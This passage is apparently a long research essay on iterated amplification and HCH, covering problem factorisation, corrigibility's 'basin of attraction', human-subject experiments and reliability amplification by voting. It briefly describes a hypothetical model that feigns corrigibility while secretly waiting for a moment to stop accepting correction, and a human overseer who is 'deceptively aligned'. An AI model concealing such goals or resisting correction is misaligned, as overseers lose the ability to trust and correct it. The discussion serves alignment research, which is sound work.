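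One commenter guessed that the Hughs would have to take the theorem-prover apart, work out why it succeeds, and then reason the same way, which the commenter thought plausible but resource-intensive. Christiano had assumed that HCH has only a modest overhead, needing k times the budget of whatever it is meant to match. But understanding an opaque program might require new theory, and the budget needed could then grow much faster than the size of the program.

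The number of extra training rounds needed depends heavily on how fast the labour grows with the size of the program to be matched. With ten copies per Hugh, if the labour grows as the cube of the program's size, matching a program of size one million takes 10¹⁸ units of labour, or about 18 rounds. If it grows exponentially, as 10 to the power of the size, matching the same program takes about a million rounds. Hugh might then be universal in principle but never catch up in practice.

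Another commenter suggested a lower requirement when HCH's job is to screen other programs for danger. The Hughs could treat any computation they can't understand within their budget as suspect. This is a sensible precaution, but it gives up theorems that only an opaque prover can find.

In a separate discussion of the objection, someone argued that Ramanujan probably thought much like other brilliant mathematicians, so anyone able to imitate a modern Fields Medalist could imitate him too. That may be right about Ramanujan, but it requires the base human to be one of the best mathematicians alive, not just a careful person.

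Ordinary insight poses a milder version of the problem. A commenter on Christiano's 2018 post *Prize for probable problems* asked about solutions that suddenly occur to someone after hours or years of thinking. People can't observe how they arrive at such ideas, so it is hard to see how they could divide the work among copies of themselves. The reply was that this is the same difficulty as the translator's knowledge of French, which the impoverished overseer loses.

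Christiano had already raised the general worry that important parts of thinking might be too big to learn safely from a person, yet impossible to split safely. He put it first among the obstacles he thought might make the approach fail. If that worry is correct, small tasks make candidates more alike by removing the abilities in which they differ. For example, Ramanujan and a conscientious accountant would probably give much the same answers if they worked on two words at a time.

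### Can people divide problems at all?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who had worked at several start-ups, doubted that ordinary problems divide well either. He presented his attack on problem factorisation, or splitting a task among many workers, as a one-sided rant and said his considered opinions were kinder. He described HCH as an infinite bureaucracy and observed that real bureaucracies work badly even though most bureaucrats are decent people trying to help. He thinks this is because clean ways of dividing a problem are scarce and people are poor at finding new ones. He acknowledged that production lines and competitive markets divide some problems very well, but a system that has to handle problems in general fails if there is even one essential piece that nobody can split.

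Wentworth also argued that some judgment can't be delegated. He expects a business owner who knows no law and a lawyer who doesn't know the business to write a worse contract together than an owner with legal training would write alone, and he says centuries of commerce haven't produced a good general solution to this problem. Hiring more lawyers doesn't help, because an owner who can't tell an expert from a prestigious fake probably can't tell who could judge the experts either.

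If Wentworth is right, there may be no single threshold of ability. The top Hugh would need to know enough law to recognise a good contract and enough engineering to recognise a good tunnel, and a billion assistants could not make up for a lack of either. Universality requires that Hugh can build such judgments from smaller ones he can already make, such as whether a clause contradicts an earlier one. The example of the owner and the lawyer is weak evidence against this, since no owner has ever had a million days to spend on one contract.

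Several people answered Wentworth. Shah listed ways in which copies of an AI model differ from office workers. The copies would share aims and have less politics. Developers could design one elaborate working method that every copy would have, whereas each new employee needs separate training. And if each question had two subquestions, 100 rounds of training would approximate a bureaucracy of 2¹⁰⁰ workers, which could use strategies that no human office has been able to try. Wentworth accepted the point about a common method, but said that real bureaucracies get worse as they grow, and that anyone could defend any scheme by supposing that things change at enormous scale.

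Wei Dai pointed out that economists explain most of the inefficiency of organisations by the different interests of the people in them, so copies who want the same thing should avoid it. Wentworth replied that he had worked in companies of about 20 people who broadly wanted the same thing and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Another participant described housemates who trusted one another completely but spent hours each week negotiating rules about covid. They stopped once they priced risk at one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection, because the price gave them a quick way to tell each other how much things mattered.

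An engineer in the discussion agreed that ten people can design a better device than one, but in his experience they have to explain things to one another constantly. He thought that a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would wreck the project. A tree of one-day copies is much closer to the hundred-person project.

The most revealing exchange was about what the base human must already know. One defender thought Wentworth had shown that HCH is wasteful, which it has the resources to be, but not that it is incapable. The defender suggested that instead of splitting the question, the top H could give all of it to many teams that criticise one another's work, and spend over 99 per cent of the effort on checking. Wentworth objected that every such fix adds to a "giant unstated list" of things that H has to do right. The defender agreed that there is such a list, but said it is the reason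 for having an H, since developers who could write it out probably wouldn't need one.

The defender was pretty confident that a hand-picked team with good tools would find what it needed after a couple of weeks with its own HCH. Wentworth answered that if the team can't work out beforehand which questions to ask, it won't learn what it has missed by watching the tree work. Both therefore required a lot of H, but they disagreed over whether a very good team would meet that requirement.

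People's guesses about how able the base human must be may be unreliable. When Wentworth imagined a tree of copies of himself, he pictured them declining to take part, so a base human must be willing as well as able. He expected that most people think a bureaucracy of their own copies would outperform existing ones, and that most of them are wrong. Shah thought a coalition of his own copies would do far better than he would alone, as long as they had time to get used to a common method.

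### Experiments with programs and models

The experiments of Christiano and colleagues can't show how able H has to be, because a hand-written program played H. In one of their five tasks, the model received a shuffling of 64 items and had to work out where an item would be after the shuffling was repeated up to 64 times. Such questions divide perfectly, because 64 repetitions are 32 repetitions followed by another 32, and so on down to one. The other tasks included finding the distance between two points in a network with 64 points and 128 links, and working out the value of a variable after 64 assignments.

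Iterated amplification learned all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown compared with ordinary training on the correct answers, although each question took about twice as much computation. This shows that the training loop can work without an outside measure of success. But the program always split questions the right way, so the experiments did not test whether people can do this, which Wentworth doubts. Christiano and colleagues say the results provide no evidence about whether humans can decompose interesting real tasks.

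EleutherAI, an open research group, tested what a weak reasoner gains when someone else has found a good way to split the work. It gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, arithmetic expressions with brackets nested one, two or three deep.

| Depth of nesting | Correct when answering directly | Correct when working step by step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 66% |
| 2 | 4% | 39% |
| 3 | 2% | 17% |

Splitting the work helped at every depth, and the relative gain grew from about four times to about eleven. Accuracy still collapsed, because one wrong step spoils the final answer. GPT-3 is very weak by present standards, and a model that calculated better would have stayed accurate to a greater depth. How deep the procedure can go therefore depends on the ability of the base, at least while nothing in the procedure catches mistakes.

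### Experiments with people

Ought, a research organisation that studied factored cognition, used real participants in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). An expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. The expert then built a small argument for the claim from subclaims and short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine it. Each judge saw one step of the argument, without the review, and estimated how likely the claim in that step was to be true. At least four people judged every step, and the argument passed only if all its steps did.

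The analysis covered 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, with 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. Under the rules for combining judgments that worked best on these data, one-step arguments led to the right verdict 65 per cent of the time, and two-layer arguments, which had about four steps each, 69 per cent. Calling every claim false would have been right 51 per cent of the time. The difference between the one-step and two-layer results is two arguments out of 49, and Ought says the results don't show whether depth helped. Under two other sets of rules, accuracy for the deeper arguments was 59 and 55 per cent.

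Small, separate judgments therefore gave some information, but much less than reading the whole review did. In eight of the nine cases where a false claim passed, judges failed to notice that some of the necessary evidence was missing. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", which the reviewer meant as an insult to people in their twenties. This was clear from the whole review but not from any short quotation.

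Judges also disagreed widely about the same step, and on average they leaned towards believing claims, even false ones. This matters for choosing a base human because in HCH every judge would have the same person's leanings. Ought didn't sort the judges by skill, so the experiment can't show whether more skilled people would have done better. Its own staff, who had read the text, did the dividing. In eight of the twelve cases where a true claim failed, mistakes by the people building the argument played a substantial part, so skill at dividing seems to matter at least as much as skill at judging.

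In an earlier experiment in autumn 2018, which involved some of the same people, participants also had to divide up the problems themselves. Programmers worked in relay on mathematical puzzles that one of them might solve alone in 20 to 90 minutes. Each had ten minutes with a shared document and the code so far before handing over to someone new. The 103 volunteers worked for a total of 48 hours, starting 40 puzzles and solving four. One puzzle passed through 41 people, and a mistake in a single line of code remained to the end because nobody had time to find it. One participant recalled doing best when an earlier participant had left a clear task that didn't require understanding the whole puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

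Wentworth thought this confirmed what anyone who has worked in a company already knows. The organisers were more cautious, since the players were new to the method and the puzzles or the software might have been to blame. The amount of work was also tiny, at about seven turns per puzzle (48 hours over 40 puzzles), and universality implies results only for very large trees. Before anyone had played, Shah had estimated that one of the harder puzzles would take more than 250 hours in relay, or about 1,500 people, and might never be solved unless one of the players could solve it alone in under ten minutes. He would have been much more optimistic if each player had 30 minutes.

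Shah's exception may have occurred in the relay. A participant told Wentworth that the shared notes were mostly useless, and that eventually one player, supposedly usually the same one, would ignore them and solve the whole puzzle in a single turn. This account is second-hand, and the organisers published some examples of players building on one another's work. If the account is accurate, though, some of the relay's few successes came from one very able player, whose ability would be missing from a tree made of copies of anyone else.

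## Does the base human need good values, or only a wish to help?

A very able Hugh could still use his ability against the person asking the question. Choosing somebody with good values would guard against this, but the developers would have to decide which values are good and find out whether a candidate holds them. Christiano's approach requires less. If it works, the base human mainly has to want to help the person asking, and want that person to stay informed and in control.

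### An induction on helpfulness

The safety argument for iterated amplification is that if H is trustworthy, each new model will be as trustworthy as the one before. How convincing this is depends on what "trustworthy" means. If it means having exactly the right values, each round of training could distort them slightly, and after fifty rounds these small errors might add up to a large one. Christiano used to say that systems should stay "benign", meaning that they act according to people's preferences, but he admitted that the concept was slippery.

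In *Corrigibility*, an essay from June 2017, he wrote that he should have been arguing for corrigibility instead. With that change, the argument goes like this:

1. H wants to help whoever asks the question, and wants them to be able to notice and correct H's mistakes.
2. When H works with assistants who want the same, the whole group acts that way too.
3. A model that learns to do what the group does also learns to act that way.
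4. Repeating steps 2 and 3 gives every later model the same property.

Wanting to help and having good values can lead to different behavior when the helper disagrees with the person asking. Imagine a Hugh who cares deeply about the city and is sure that transit design A is best for it. He gives the council honest answers because honest answers usually lead to good transport. Christiano warns that this sort of cooperation is fragile, since a slight difference in values can turn the two sides into adversaries. Once the council leans towards design B, this Hugh has a reason to skew his cost estimates. A second Hugh, who has cruder ideas about transport but wants the council to understand its choice and make it, has no such reason. By Christiano's argument, the second Hugh is the safer base human, even if the first has better values.

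### A ravine instead of a balance beam

Christiano thinks a rough understanding of what people want is enough, and he doesn't expect any system to have a perfect one. He argues that a system that knows its overseer's preferences only approximately still knows that the overseer would like the approximation to improve. When it helps build a successor, it will therefore try to give the successor a more accurate understanding than its own. Most agents would instead pass on whatever preferences they had, including the errors.

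He calls this a "broad basin of attraction", meaning that systems starting from many different places move towards the same good outcome. He compares AI systems that design their own successors to people walking along the bottom of a ravine, where the slope brings them back if they stray, rather than along a balance beam, where any slip means a fall.

Some invented numbers show how much difference this could make. Say that each round of training adds one unit of error to the system's picture of what H wants, always in the same direction, and that the system stops accepting correction once the error passes 10 units. If nothing corrects the error, it reaches 10 units after ten rounds. If the system also removes a fifth of the error it inherits, the error after each round is

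eₙ₊₁ = 0.8eₙ + 1

The error never goes above 5 units, because at that point the system removes as much error as the round adds. Small slips no longer pile up, and it takes about five extra units of error in a single round to push the system out of the basin. This is roughly why Christiano says corrigibility lets developers treat failures as discrete events.

He also thinks the basin is easy to enter. A system doesn't need a detailed model of people to predict that they want a machine to stop when they press its off button, or that they don't want it to lie to them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, objected that this seems easy only to humans. He agrees that corrigibility is simpler than the whole of human values, but thinks it would be very hard to learn from examples because deference is an unnatural way for a mind to work. Christiano replied that, for any kind of mind, judging whether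 a plan misleads someone is easier than inventing a deceptive plan. He planned for models to learn corrigibility from people who supervise each step of their reasoning, so they would get it from H, who would already have it.

A participant in a later discussion noticed that the basin argument makes two claims. The first is that a fully corrigible system won't drift, because it will notice and repair any loss of corrigibility. The second is that a partly corrigible system will help its developers make it fully corrigible. Iterated amplification probably needs both to be true, because no real H is perfectly corrigible.

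### Does any real person pass the first step?

People often act against their own considered values. Someone asked Christiano whether an assistant with a perfect model of what its operator approves of would be aligned with that operator if he were extremely weak-willed. Christiano answered that people don't have values in any precise sense until they deliberate in some way, and that the result depends on how they do it. He said he would reach somewhat different values by writing than by talking to himself, though he expected such differences to shrink with further thought. He also said a single human is unlikely to be aligned with anything, just as two people with different values aren't until they coordinate well enough.

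The first step of the induction requires only that H try to help. If it required H to act on H's own considered values, this answer would defeat the induction. Christiano thinks people can build on something they can't fully define. For example, a sailmaker needs to know some facts about the wind, but doesn't need a complete definition of it.

H's wish to help also has to outweigh H's other motives. The questioner who had worried about H's reasons for not answering straightforwardly described a case where H's good values are the problem. If the person asking has huge resources, H may think it most beneficial to persuade them to use those resources better, and consider a direct answer a waste. If H gives the direct answer only to stay on the project, the questioner said, then part of H is "deceptively aligned", and a model that learns from H may learn that too. A candidate with strong moral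 convictions therefore brings a risk that a more easygoing person might not.

Christiano thinks training can improve H but expects most weaknesses to remain, so the developers have to use H in a way that works despite them.

### Helping whoever asked

The second step of the induction moves from one helpful person to a helpful group. Christiano explained that each copy inside the tree is corrigible to whoever asked it the question, usually another copy. He didn't think it mattered whether the asker was the final user. The copy working on maintenance costs helps the copy who asked about costs, and doesn't know whether its answer serves the council.

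Whether the whole tree is helpful therefore depends on how the questions fit together. Christiano gives an example in which every copy helps honestly, but two harmless questions combine into a system with no reason to accept correction. He called it "tricky" to join several agents into a stronger one without introducing this sort of behaviour, and could see why someone might think the whole problem lies in that step.

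After the 2017 essay, he wrote that he was less convinced that corrigibility was the right way to reason about behaviour inside amplification. He was still fairly convinced that it was a good way to reason about the finished system from outside, and he thought it was closer to right than "benign". This weakens the link between the base human's character and the system's. If each round doesn't preserve a copy's wish to help, developers could choose a thoroughly helpful H and still get a system that resists correction. They would need a separate reason to trust the arrangement of questions.

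Yudkowsky tends to distrust any inductive process that couldn't, in principle, go straight from start to end. Christiano agreed that a safe method of amplification could probably build a safe AI in one step, though that AI would need a great deal of computation. He called this a great reason to think amplification will be hard.

Distillation, the third step, could also produce a model that only seems corrigible. One critic imagined a model that spends 99 per cent of its thinking on acting corrigibly and a well-hidden 1 per cent on looking for a moment to stop. The critic suspected that there is a broad basin of seeming corrigibility. Christiano replied that a model waiting to turn on people isn't in the basin of corrigibility. He argued only that leaving the basin takes a discrete event, which developers need other methods to prevent or detect. In his 2017 essay, he also concedes that corrigibility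 learned from people doesn't protect against failures in the learning process.

### Newer doubts about the basin

Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, treat the basin as a hypothesis and propose experiments to test it. They would train language models whose only goal is to keep a designated person, the principal, able to understand, correct and control them. Such a model might find it useful to become more corrigible, which would draw it further into the basin. They plan to test whether corrigibility survives as models grow from 7 billion parameters to more than 70 billion.

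In one of Potham and Harms's training examples, the principal orders a pamphlet claiming that Hollywood invented the Holocaust, and the agent refuses and offers accurate history instead. They label the refusal wrong because the agent is pursuing something other than the principal's ability to correct it. They also want technical limits that apply whatever the principal orders, and certification programmes that check principals for technical competence, ethical grounding and decision-making ability. An H who met their standard of corrigibility would write the pamphlet for anyone who asked, so developers who want an H who would refuse are choosing partly for values.

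In November 2025 Max Harms, one of the two, identified serious flaws in this line of work, starting with a mathematical definition of what the AI should maximise. A simplified version is

power = 𝔼[v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′))]

Here f(a, b) is the world that the AI brings about when a person's real values are a and their instructions express values b, while v and v′ are sets of values drawn at random. Harms wanted to reward an AI for following instructions, but the worlds where instructions match the person's real values enter the formula only with a minus sign, so the AI can raise its score by making those worlds terrible. In real use, people's instructions usually match their values. Harms said that none of the other researchers who read the work seemed to notice the problem, and recommended keeping the formula only as a cautionary tale. If experts struggle to write down what helping someone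 means, a model may have to learn it from people's example, which makes the choice of those people matter more.

Harms also now thinks the basin metaphor can mislead by suggesting that a nearly corrigible system is one small adjustment away from a fully corrigible one. A small change to a neural network may greatly change how corrigible it is, and the last improvement may require a completely different design. Harms still considers corrigibility a more promising target than human values.

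Harms credits this objection to Jeremy Gillen, whose essay *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* appeared in December 2025. Gillen compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test their ship only on a lake. They will soon find and fix the leaks, but the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, so they also need to work out what waves and salt will do to each part. AI developers have no comparable theory, and their easiest remedy is to train against whatever bad behaviour they have seen, which may remove the symptom and leave the cause. Gillen therefore expects developers to run out of visible faults long before they have fixed all the faults, and thinks this route is nearly certain to fail.

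A commenter asked why the AI couldn't notice and report its own faults as they began to appear. Gillen granted that this could sometimes happen but thought most such changes would be too quick. For example, people usually realise all at once that they don't endorse one of their habits. The commenter answered that people often take years to change the habit itself and tend to lose their religion in stages. Gillen accepted the comparison with religion, likening the developers to a pastor trying to catch the doubts in time. Both were guessing how often there would be time. Gillen's near-certainty comes from imagining ways an AI might go wrong, which Gillen admits can exaggerate the danger.

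Gillen illustrates hidden faults with human psychology, such as a desire that someone never acts on because it is out of reach, or good habits that last only until the person examines them. The nodes in HCH are people, so these examples apply to them directly. Developers who interview a candidate for H are also testing under easier conditions than H will face in use, so they could miss such faults.

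Byrnes, who rejects iterated amplification, hopes to keep the idea of an AI that does only what its supervisors would approve of. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, from March 2026, he describes a man who takes pride in being honest because someone he admires values honesty. The man would love this person's praise but won't trick them into giving it, because the version of them in his head disapproves of the trick. Similarly, an AI's internal model of its supervisor might keep it from planning to deceive the real one. Wei Dai asked what would correct the imagined supervisor if its approval drifted away from what is good. Byrnes said he had no plan for aligning AI yet and was only studying how such motives work. Gillen also doubts imagined overseers, because a simple one is easy to fool and a detailed one has blind spots that the thinker knows about.

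### What if the overseer is wrong?

Even if the basin is real, it leads only to what the overseer wants. In the calculation where each round removes a fifth of the error, the error was the distance between the system's picture of H's wishes and H's actual wishes. The correction doesn't reduce the distance between H's wishes and what H would want after more thought.

In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022), Wei Dai treats the overseer and the corrigible AI as one agent, whose preferences are a distorted version of the overseer's true ones. This assumes that people can be wrong about their own values. An overseer might give too much weight to a current ideology, or have no interest in arguments against their moral beliefs. They might also be careless in unfamiliar situations, such as when judging which AI-made experiences are safe or how to treat messages that an AI has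 optimised to persuade them.

He says that concluding that a corrigible AI is safe seems to require a second basin, around human values, so that a person and an AI who start with distorted values still end up with the right ones. But if that basin exists, developers could aim at human values directly and rely on it to correct their mistakes, which would make Christiano's reason for preferring corrigibility much weaker.

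One reply was that distortions don't accumulate in a chain of corrigible systems. When an ordinary agent builds a successor, the successor takes its values from its maker and inherits any errors in them. Corrigible successors all refer back to the same overseer, and it would be strange if every one of them made the same mistake about that person. If the overseer has deeper values than the ones they state, an AI that understands people well enough should be able to find them.

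Iterated amplification fits this reply well because the same H takes part in every round, but this also means that H's distortions enter at every round. Whether the AI looks for H's deeper values also depends on whether H wants it to. Christiano's idea of corrigibility includes helping people clarify their preferences, but people can decline that help. If Hugh dislikes hearing arguments against his moral beliefs, he won't ask his copies for any, and the copies will dislike them just as much.

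Another commenter thought that most of these distortions would be unfortunate but not catastrophic unless they became permanent. The commenter argued that a corrigible AI leaves people free to change their minds, while an AI that learned values directly might lock in its best guess. Wei Dai was not persuaded, because he thought overseers with bad habits of thought could also lock in their mistakes, and that an AI that had learned people's values could at least be easier to inspect for such habits.

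Someone else suggested that the basin around human values is thick in some directions and thin in others, so careful people could stay inside it. Wei Dai asked how likely humanity was to be careful enough. By his generous estimate, three people in the world were working full-time on how AI risk relates to philosophical method and to people's preferences about their own preferences.

If he is right, the base human needs more than a wish to help others. H also has to be willing to let other people change H's mind, which is already a fairly demanding value.

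### Who makes the value judgments?

Christiano claims that H makes few value judgments because most of them come from the process H takes part in. If that is right, this worry is much weaker.

His questioner's concern was that H makes value judgments without being asked, because every free-text reply contains an implicit one. For example, a copy of Hugh who estimates maintenance costs has to choose between a middle figure and a cautious one. He also may or may not mention that the cheaper contractor has a poor safety record, though nobody asked him about safety.

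Free text leaves a lot of room for such choices. If H picks one of ten prepared answers, the reply carries at most 3.3 bits of information. A fifty-word reply from a vocabulary of 10,000 words can carry up to about 660 bits. Developers could restrict replies, but that would exclude the contractor's safety record along with Hugh's biases.

Christiano accepts that H will make errors, including systematic ones, but says that most of them don't seem to contribute to "large-scale consequentialist behavior within HCH", by which he means the tree as a whole pursuing goals of its own. This is compatible with much of what the questioner says. A Hugh who always prefers cautious figures may change which transit design wins, but he won't make the tree work against the council. Developers can tolerate many small value judgments like this if they mainly want to avoid a catastrophe, but the same judgments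 matter a great deal if they want the tree's answers to be right by the city's standards.

### Questions without an answer key

Some judgments are difficult even for a kind and fair person. For example, how much a cost decades from now should count is partly an ethical question, and kindness alone won't let Hugh answer it. Wei Dai's argument from philosophical difficulty is that a powerful AI will force people to answer many such questions, and that nobody understands how to tell good answers from bad ones.

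He argues that engineers can test whether a design works by experiment, so they can push machine learning hard without going far wrong. Philosophers have no equivalent test, so he expects AI either to speed up technology more than philosophy or to speed up philosophy in ways that people can't check. He also doubts that anyone could later undo damage done to people's values in the meantime.

The other participant in this discussion suggested that the overseer could work on philosophy together with a corrigible AI, which should be easier than doing so now without one. He expected AI systems to end up with roughly the same mix of abilities as humans, because the processes that produce them seemed likely to be somewhat similar, but admitted that he had no good arguments for his optimism. Wei Dai agreed that AI systems might acquire the ability to do philosophy, as people somehow did, but thought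 relying on this was risky because nobody knows how people acquired it. Even if an AI seemed to help, people might not be able to tell whether it was leading them astray.

A larger tree doesn't help, since Hugh's copies will tend to find the same bad ethical arguments convincing. A writer on corrigible AI concluded that the outcome could be catastrophic even if the AI never turns against its operators, and that the operators should therefore be "metaphilosophically competent", or good at telling sound philosophical reasoning from unsound. Developers could work with a kind, helpful candidate for years without learning whether they had this ability.

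### Motive, competence and policy

Christiano also thinks H's competence explains more of the variation in outcomes than H's motives do, at least in the case that worries him most, where a model's heavily optimised outputs push H into harmful behaviour. He thinks any human would find such outputs hard to deal with, and that the developers' other tools for handling these situations also matter more than H's motives. He gave no data for this, and he was talking about contractors whom the developers coach and monitor. Under those conditions, the developers would probably gain more from training ordinary decent people well than from searching for someone unusually good.

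Hubinger, who thinks HCH's alignment probably depends heavily on the specific humans in it and the policy they follow, seems to disagree. But Hubinger was describing the ideal tree, which has no managers outside it to coach anyone. The judgment also covers both competence and motive, since Hubinger worries that the humans might carry out a misaligned policy either on purpose or by accident.

Hubinger is hopeful because the ideal tree consists entirely of humans, and the developers can control what those humans do. H's policy is the whole way H responds to questions, including any rules H follows, and developers can write some of those rules. For example, they could tell Hugh to look up the residents' priorities before he weighs usefulness against cost. When the rules are that specific, someone else in Hugh's place would give much the same answer, but Hugh has to rely on his own values for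 questions the rules don't cover.

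## Do one person's mistakes cancel out or build up in the tree?

Even a Hugh who wants to help and follows the rules will make mistakes. Some are random errors, such as wrongly adding up a column of figures that he would get right on a day when he was less tired. Others are systematic errors, or blind spots, which he makes every time, such as forgetting that building projects tend to overrun.

Suppose Hugh's copies split the 900 million cost of building transit design A into 100 items of 9 million each, and each copy's estimate is off by 10 per cent, or 0.9 million. If the errors are random, some estimates will be too high and others too low, so most of the error cancels and the total will typically be off by about √100 × 0.9 = 9 million, or 1 per cent. But if the error is systematic and every copy guesses 10 per cent too low, nothing cancels and the total is also 10 per cent too low, or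 90 million.

A systematic error doesn't always lead to a bad decision. If Hugh is equally optimistic about every cost of both designs, the cheaper design will still look cheaper. If he is optimistic about construction but not maintenance, the comparison will favour A, which costs more to build and less to run.

### One person's guesses and many people's

Some real data show how little one person gains by repeating a judgment. van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, analysed 1.2 million guesses from competitions at a Dutch casino chain. Visitors guessed how many pearls, diamonds or casino chips were in a container shaped like a champagne glass, and the closest guesses shared €100,000. Many people guessed more than once. The analysis, which uses a logarithmic scale, splits the error in person i's guess number j into three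 parts:

error = µ + uᵢ + vᵢⱼ

Here µ is the error the whole population shares, uᵢ is that person's own bias, and vᵢⱼ is the noise in that guess. Averaging many guesses by one person removes only the noise. Averaging across many people also removes the personal biases, but µ remains.

Write τ² for the variance of the personal biases and σ² for the variance of the noise. Leaving µ aside, unlimited guesses from one person still have an error of τ², while single guesses from T people have an average error of (τ² + σ²)/T. The two are equal when

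T = 1 + σ²/τ²

With adjustments for learning, van Dolder and van den Assem put T between 1.46 and 1.57. So personal bias varied about twice as much as noise, and the average of endless guesses from Hugh would be about as accurate as the average of guesses from one and a half strangers. The shared error could be large too. In 2015 the geometric mean of the guesses, which suits such lopsided data, was 86 per cent too high.

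Guesses that a person made at the same moment had a correlation of more than 0.8, compared with about 0.5 for guesses made several weeks apart. Copies of Hugh are worse off, because they all start from the same state of mind. Five identical Hughs who read the same question under identical conditions would write the same answer, including any mistake. Repetition removes random error only if something differs between the copies, such as the time of day or the order in which they read their notes. Estimating pearls is also very different from planning a transit system, so the two-to-one ratio may not hold for Hugh's work.

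### Reliability amplification

Splitting a task also makes random failures more common. If an answer depends on ten copies, and each goes wrong 1 per cent of the time, at least one will go wrong in nearly 10 per cent of answers. After several rounds of splitting, at least one copy somewhere in the tree would almost always fail.

Christiano's remedy is reliability amplification, which combines several copies that usually behave well into a group that behaves well more often. He is concerned with harmful behaviour rather than arithmetic slips. In his example, on one day in a million he has an irresistible urge to watch the world burn, and he wants a group that has this urge only one day in a billion.

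In the version he proposed in October 2016, three copies talk for a while and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the program picks at random from the proposals with the most votes. Suppose each copy has a probability ε of having gone bad. The chance of two or more bad copies is only about 3ε². The chance of exactly one is about 3ε, and if the group then chose at random, it would pick the bad proposal a third of the time. The failure rate would be about ε, the same as for a single copy. The method therefore works only if the two good copies can recognise good proposals better than chance. If they let the bad one through once in thirty times, the failure rate falls to about a tenth of ε.

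Engineers who want a reliable calculation can run it three times and take the majority answer. This works because a calculation has one right answer, whereas three sensible copies of Hugh may propose three different transit plans. In Christiano's example, each copy picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If the copies with good answers can't agree on one of them, the failure rate can't fall below 1 per cent. Over a series of decisions, the copies also need a plan that they all understand, so that two can carry on when the third fails. No copy must be much cleverer than the others, because two humans would probably lose an argument with a malicious superintelligence. The copies also have less time for the question itself, because they spend some of it on discussion.

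Whether voting keeps pace with the growth of the tree depends on how reliable Hugh is to begin with. In the best case, two good copies always prevail over one bad one, and voting turns a failure rate of ε into about 3ε². Suppose each round of amplification first makes failures ten times as common. A full round then turns ε into about

3 × (10ε)² = 300ε²

This helps only if ε is below 1/300. If Hugh fails 1 per cent of the time, the failure rate rises to about 2.6 per cent after one round and 13 per cent after two. If he fails 0.1 per cent of the time, it drops to about 0.03 per cent after one round and keeps dropping.

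Blind spots don't follow this formula. If the copies all fail on the same one question in 10,000, they vote unanimously for a wrong answer to it. The failure rate grows with the tree, to about 0.1 per cent after one round, 1 per cent after two and 10 per cent after three.

A reader of the proposal noticed that voting can even do harm. If Hugh gets a kind of question wrong 70 per cent of the time, a majority of five Hughs will get it wrong 84 per cent of the time. Christiano treats such consistent failures as a separate problem, which he plans to address by cutting questions into pieces too small to mislead anyone.

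### Five Hughs and a hundred questions

Suppose Hugh always gets 2 per cent of questions wrong and, on the remaining 98 per cent, makes a random mistake 8 per cent of the time. His total error rate is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.08 = 0.0984

or about 9.8 per cent. Now let several copies answer each question separately and take the majority answer. With five copies, the majority is wrong on an ordinary question only if at least three of them slip:

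10 × 0.08³ × 0.92² + 5 × 0.08⁴ × 0.92 + 0.08⁵ ≈ 0.0045

This assumes that each question has only one wrong answer, so the mistaken copies agree with one another.

| Copies voting | Error on ordinary questions | Error on blind-spot questions | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 100% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 0.45% | 100% | 2.4% |
| 9 | 0.03% | 100% | 2.0% |

Five copies cut the random error by a factor of nearly eighteen but the total error by only four. Using more than five barely helps, because the total error can't fall below 2 per cent.

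A total error of 2.4 per cent may sound tolerable, but a task in the tree consists of many questions. If a task uses 100 of them, the chance that it meets at least one of Hugh's blind spots is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

So 87 per cent of tasks contain a mistake that voting can't correct, however many Hughs vote. Voting in groups of five would leave about 64 per cent of tasks without errors if Hugh had no blind spots, but with them it leaves about 8 per cent.

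Unanimity is also a misleading guide to which answers to trust. In this example, five Hughs answer about two-thirds of the questions unanimously, and about 3 per cent of those answers are wrong. When the Hughs disagree, the majority is wrong only about 1.3 per cent of the time, because disagreement shows that the question isn't in a blind spot.

The 87 per cent depends on two assumptions, one of which is that blind spots turn up independently from question to question. In practice, the questions within a task are related. At the extreme, all of Hugh's blind spots might lie in a single subject, such as tunnelling. Then 2 per cent of tasks would consist entirely of questions he gets wrong, and the other 98 per cent would contain none. The average number of such mistakes per task is still two, but they all fall on a few tasks, where everything the copies write is consistent and wrong.

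The other assumption is that nobody higher up in the tree checks the answers. Hugh can sometimes catch his own systematic mistakes by asking a different question. A Hugh who always underestimates construction costs might still answer correctly when asked what the last three cities paid for a similar line, and a Hugh higher up could notice that the two figures don't match. This works only if he thinks to ask the second question and the same bias doesn't affect the answer.

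### Checkers with other blind spots

A checker other than Hugh can catch his mistakes without relying on this luck. Suppose an engineer called Grace reviews every answer after the vote and catches 80 per cent of the mistakes that come from Hugh's blind spots. The mistakes she misses affect 0.4 per cent of questions, and the share of tasks with at least one falls from 87 to 33 per cent. If she catches only half, the share falls to 63 per cent. A sixth copy of Hugh reviewing the answers instead would catch none of these mistakes, because he has the same blind spots.

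Grace's objections help only if somebody acts on them. If the Hugh above her in the tree counts votes, she loses five to one on the questions where she is right. He would have to investigate her objections no matter how many Hughs disagree with her. Some protocols are designed to withstand systematic error, and they use better rules than counting votes.

Developers might hope that different AI models could do Grace's job cheaply. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, on questions that 100 people had already answered, and the majority of those people set the correct answer. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth, if φ is the average correlation between their errors:

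n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

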